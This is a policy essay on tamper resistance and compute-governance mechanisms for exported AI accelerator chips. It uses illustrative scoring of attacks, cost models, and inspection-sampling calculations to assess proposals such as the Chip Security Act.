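Certificates for strong physical protection are rare. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4 of FIPS 140, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. An accelerator could have a certificate at a lower level, or one that covers only its cryptographic circuits, so a buyer should check the official lists for the exact model and what its certificate covers. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how secure the relevant components of today's chips are, because the chipmakers had other attackers in mind.

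Rules based on computing power have so far relied on companies' own reports. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's voluntary system all lacked an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

The US Chip Security Act would address the smuggling of AI chips to China. In late 2026, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of stricter chip-export bills (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

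Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, sets no level of tamper resistance. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be an on-site audit, a reliable company's statement that it still has the chips, or an electronic location check. It does not direct the government to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips in the United States. Most of the meters and licences that researchers have proposed would therefore remain voluntary.

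Stronger protection might come later. Within two years of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to assess methods of preventing tampering, including what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale". It could then require better mechanisms within another two years. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier version also had a second stage, which could have covered slowing chips down as well as anti-tamper features.

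Even the location check depends on tamper resistance. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip's key is near the server. A smuggler who extracted the key could keep it on a computer in the permitted country and send the chip elsewhere. If each chip had its own key, the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

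Newsroom America reports that Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman the company could implement the bill's tracking measures, which its trade association had called "potentially infeasible". Even if the measures can be built, a chip's owner might still be able to defeat them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, favours location checks supplemented by physical inspections, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

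rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a hardware-security certification for exported chips, with "robust" tamper resistance. A regulator that had to turn "robust" into a number might well choose High, since laboratories already use it for bank cards.

### Two attacks that both score 31

The table below scores two imaginary attacks on an accelerator's licence check, using the smartcard method. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

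In the quick-repeat attack, experts in several fields use closely guarded design documents to find where and when a fault would be useful. A technician can then repeat the attack on another chip in less than a day. In the slow-repeat attack, the owner must take apart each package, reconnect the chip and record its signals for more than a month to extract its individual key.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Quick-repeat attack | Slow-repeat attack |
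|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 3 | 5 + 8 |
| Expertise | 7 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge | 6 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 22 + 9 | 13 + 18 |
| **Total** | **31, High** | **31, High** |

Both chips would just pass at AVA_VAN.5. For an owner with many accelerators, however, the cost of an attack is:

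*C* = *F* + *c* × *n*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of working out the attack, *c* is the cost of repeating it on one chip, and *n* is the number of chips. Suppose the quick-repeat attack has an *F* of $3 million and takes one working day to repeat, while the slow-repeat attack has an *F* of $1 million and takes 30 working days. Assume also that a technician with equipment costs $1,000 a working day and that no accelerators break during the repeats.

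| Chips attacked | Quick-repeat attack | Slow-repeat attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 100 | $3.1 million | $4.0 million |
| 10,000 | $13 million | $301 million |

The slow-repeat attack is cheaper for up to 68 chips. For 10,000 chips, it costs 23 times as much as the quick-repeat attack and slightly more than the accelerators themselves, at $30,000 each. The real difference could be larger, because $1,000 a day is probably too little for the rare tools needed to open each package.

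The owner gains from an attack if the value of unlocking one chip, *v*, is greater than the average cost:

*v* > *c* + *F* / *n*

Spread over 10,000 chips, the $3 million fixed cost of the quick-repeat attack adds only $300 per chip. If unlocking a chip were worth $10,000, the fixed cost would have to exceed $90 million to make the attack unprofitable. The smartcard table, by contrast, gives similar weight to identification (at most 43 points) and exploitation (at most 39).

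The value of unlocking a chip depends on the restriction. RAND's report describes a licensing scheme in which an accelerator falls back to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Defeating this scheme would restore nearly all of the chip's value. Doing so could be worth even more to an owner who is not allowed to buy unrestricted accelerators.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving accelerators a variety of designs, so that an attack on one wouldn't work on the others. If the 10,000 chips had five different designs, the quick-repeat attack would cost $25 million in total, including $15 million in fixed costs. This is nearly twice as much as before, but still only $2,500 per chip. The laboratory would also have five designs to evaluate. Frequent new generations would also make the attacker start again, provided that each one fixed the old flaws.

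A regulator could set a separate pass mark for exploitation, but the points are too coarse to do this well. A repeat that takes 90 minutes and one that takes 20 hours both score 3 for time. The method also scores only one repeat, while an owner with 10,000 chips would have good reason to automate the work. If automation cut each repeat in the slow-repeat attack from 30 days to five, the total cost would fall from $301 million to $51 million.

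It would be more useful for the laboratory to report how many hours, which tools and how many ruined chips each repeat of the attack requires, and how much of the work could be automated. The laboratory already has to estimate most of this to assign the points. The Commerce Department would need the same information for its assessment of tampering at scale.

### Secret designs and open ones

Six of the quick-repeat attack's 31 points come from the secrecy of the design. If the manufacturer published the design, the attack would score 25, or Moderate, and the chip would fail. The slow-repeat attack would still score 31 because it needs no secret information.

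Up to 9 identification points can depend on keeping the design secret. A chip that scored exactly 31 with those 9 points would fall to 22, which is rated Enhanced-Basic, if its design became public.

Makers of physical protection commonly hide how it works. Petrie and Aarne think this is because attackers have more of an advantage over defenders in hardware than in cryptography. Concealing a sensor's position costs the manufacturer almost nothing and may add months to an attack if the attacker must find the sensor first.

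But secrecy adds mainly to the fixed cost, which matters least when the owner has a large fleet. Also, if one employee leaked the documents, every chip of that design would lose the protection at once, and the manufacturer could not restore it with an update.

Governance features also need to be trusted by people who don't trust one another. An AI developer would want to know that a meter doesn't send the developer's trade secrets to a regulator, and a government would want to know that a foreign rival can't use the meter to disable the government's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to be open for inspection.

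O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely used. A secret chip that controls AI development would probably meet even more resistance, at least outside the country that designed it.

Petrie and Aarne expect states under a treaty to ask to help design or manufacture the hardware that will monitor them. A state that did help would already have the secret documents, so a laboratory that gave points for the difficulty of obtaining them would overrate the chip's protection against that state.

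Openness would also let more people look for mistakes. Outsiders might have noticed the uneven timing in Infineon's cryptographic library sooner if its code had been public, though specialists considered that type of calculation safe for years. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity of modern chips makes hidden changes harder to find, so inspectors would still need to take apart some finished chips and compare them with the design.

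O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing how the governance mechanism works while keeping the rest of the chip private. In that case, the laboratory should give no points for knowledge of the mechanism. The manufacturer would have to reach 31 points with defences that still work when the attacker understands them, which seems the right test for a feature that could be in use for years.

### A state with its own laboratories

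ENISA's table doesn't ask who the attacker is. An attack that needs several kinds of expert and several bespoke machines in both phases scores 28 points before the laboratory counts any time. If the first attack took five weeks and each repeat took less than an hour, the total would be 33, or High. (This is an illustration.)

A state with its own failure-analysis laboratories would already have the staff and machines that account for those 28 points. Repeating the attack on 10,000 accelerators would take less than 10,000 machine-hours, or about five years on one set of machines used for 2,000 hours a year. With ten sets, it would take about six months. The chip would therefore offer little protection against this state, even though it would meet the requirement for a bank card.

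Chips above the pass mark also all get the same High rating, whether their easiest attack scores 31 or 60. The thousands of specialists whom Petrie and Aarne imagine working for an openly hostile state would score no more points than a small team.

Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That may be true if each chip takes weeks, but not if each takes an hour. Factories can also rework hardware in large numbers when the profit is high enough. O'Gara and colleagues mention 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. That work is much easier than editing a circuit inside a chip, but it shows that demand for AI hardware can support large-scale rework.

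Ansari is more worried that a state might plant a weakness during design, packaging or manufacture, which would be present in a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that a state has deliberately made vulnerable to a particular laser attack. That attack might cost the state very little. The laboratory would probably never find the weakness, so the chip's official score would not reflect it.

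A High rating therefore doesn't describe what a state can do. A regulator worried about states could ask the laboratory for a second estimate that ignores the cost of experts and machines and counts only the time and chips lost each time the attack is repeated. A laboratory without the best tools would have trouble testing that estimate.

### Relying on evidence and inspections

Detecting tampering might be easier than preventing it. CNAS suggested in 2024 that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine them, and that hardening later generations could make inspections less necessary. Ansari takes a similar view and compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material.

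Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If they choose *m* chips at random from a fleet of *N*, and the owner has tampered with *t* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m* / *N*)*ᵗ*

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a tampered chip. The table gives the results for an inspection of 300 chips from a fleet of 10,000.

| Chips tampered with | Chance of finding at least one |
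|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

Inspections are therefore good at catching an owner who unlocks a large part of a fleet. The quick-repeat attack would cost only $1,300 per chip across 10,000 chips, but a company that feared prosecution would be unlikely to try it if inspectors came regularly. Even if inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would have a 78% chance of catching an owner who had altered 100 chips.

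Inspections are much worse at protecting a secret that the owner needs to steal only once. To have a 95% chance of finding one of five altered chips, inspectors would have to examine about 4,500. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could also report the altered chips as lost. Inspectors would therefore have to treat missing accelerators as possible violations, and anyone relying on a chip's reports would have to stop accepting its key as soon as the chip went missing.

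The timing of audits also matters, because an owner who knew the date could move altered accelerators out of the building or arrange for them to be under repair. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. This seems a fair objection, though Rehman has no legal background.

The marks of tampering also have to be hard to remove. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals. Most data centres already have cameras, which could make seals harder to attack.

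Petrie and Aarne also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made violations harder through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The IAEA is a better model, but its inspectors need the consent of the countries they visit and cannot shut down a nuclear plant. They can report a violation, but other countries must decide how to respond.

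Evidence of tampering does not deter an owner who openly breaks the rules, and inspectors may lose access on the first day. The main concern is then how soon the owner can run the fleet without restrictions. With 400 technicians, the quick-repeat attack would unlock 10,000 accelerators in 25 working days, or five weeks. The slow-repeat attack would take 750 working days, or about three years, by which time many of the accelerators might no longer be useful for the most advanced AI work.

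If an attack takes five weeks, other countries may not have time to agree on sanctions, whereas three years would give them time to respond. If the easiest attack were quick, the accelerators would need a tamper-responsive enclosure that still worked when the owner could practise on thousands of devices and had no reason to hide failed attempts.
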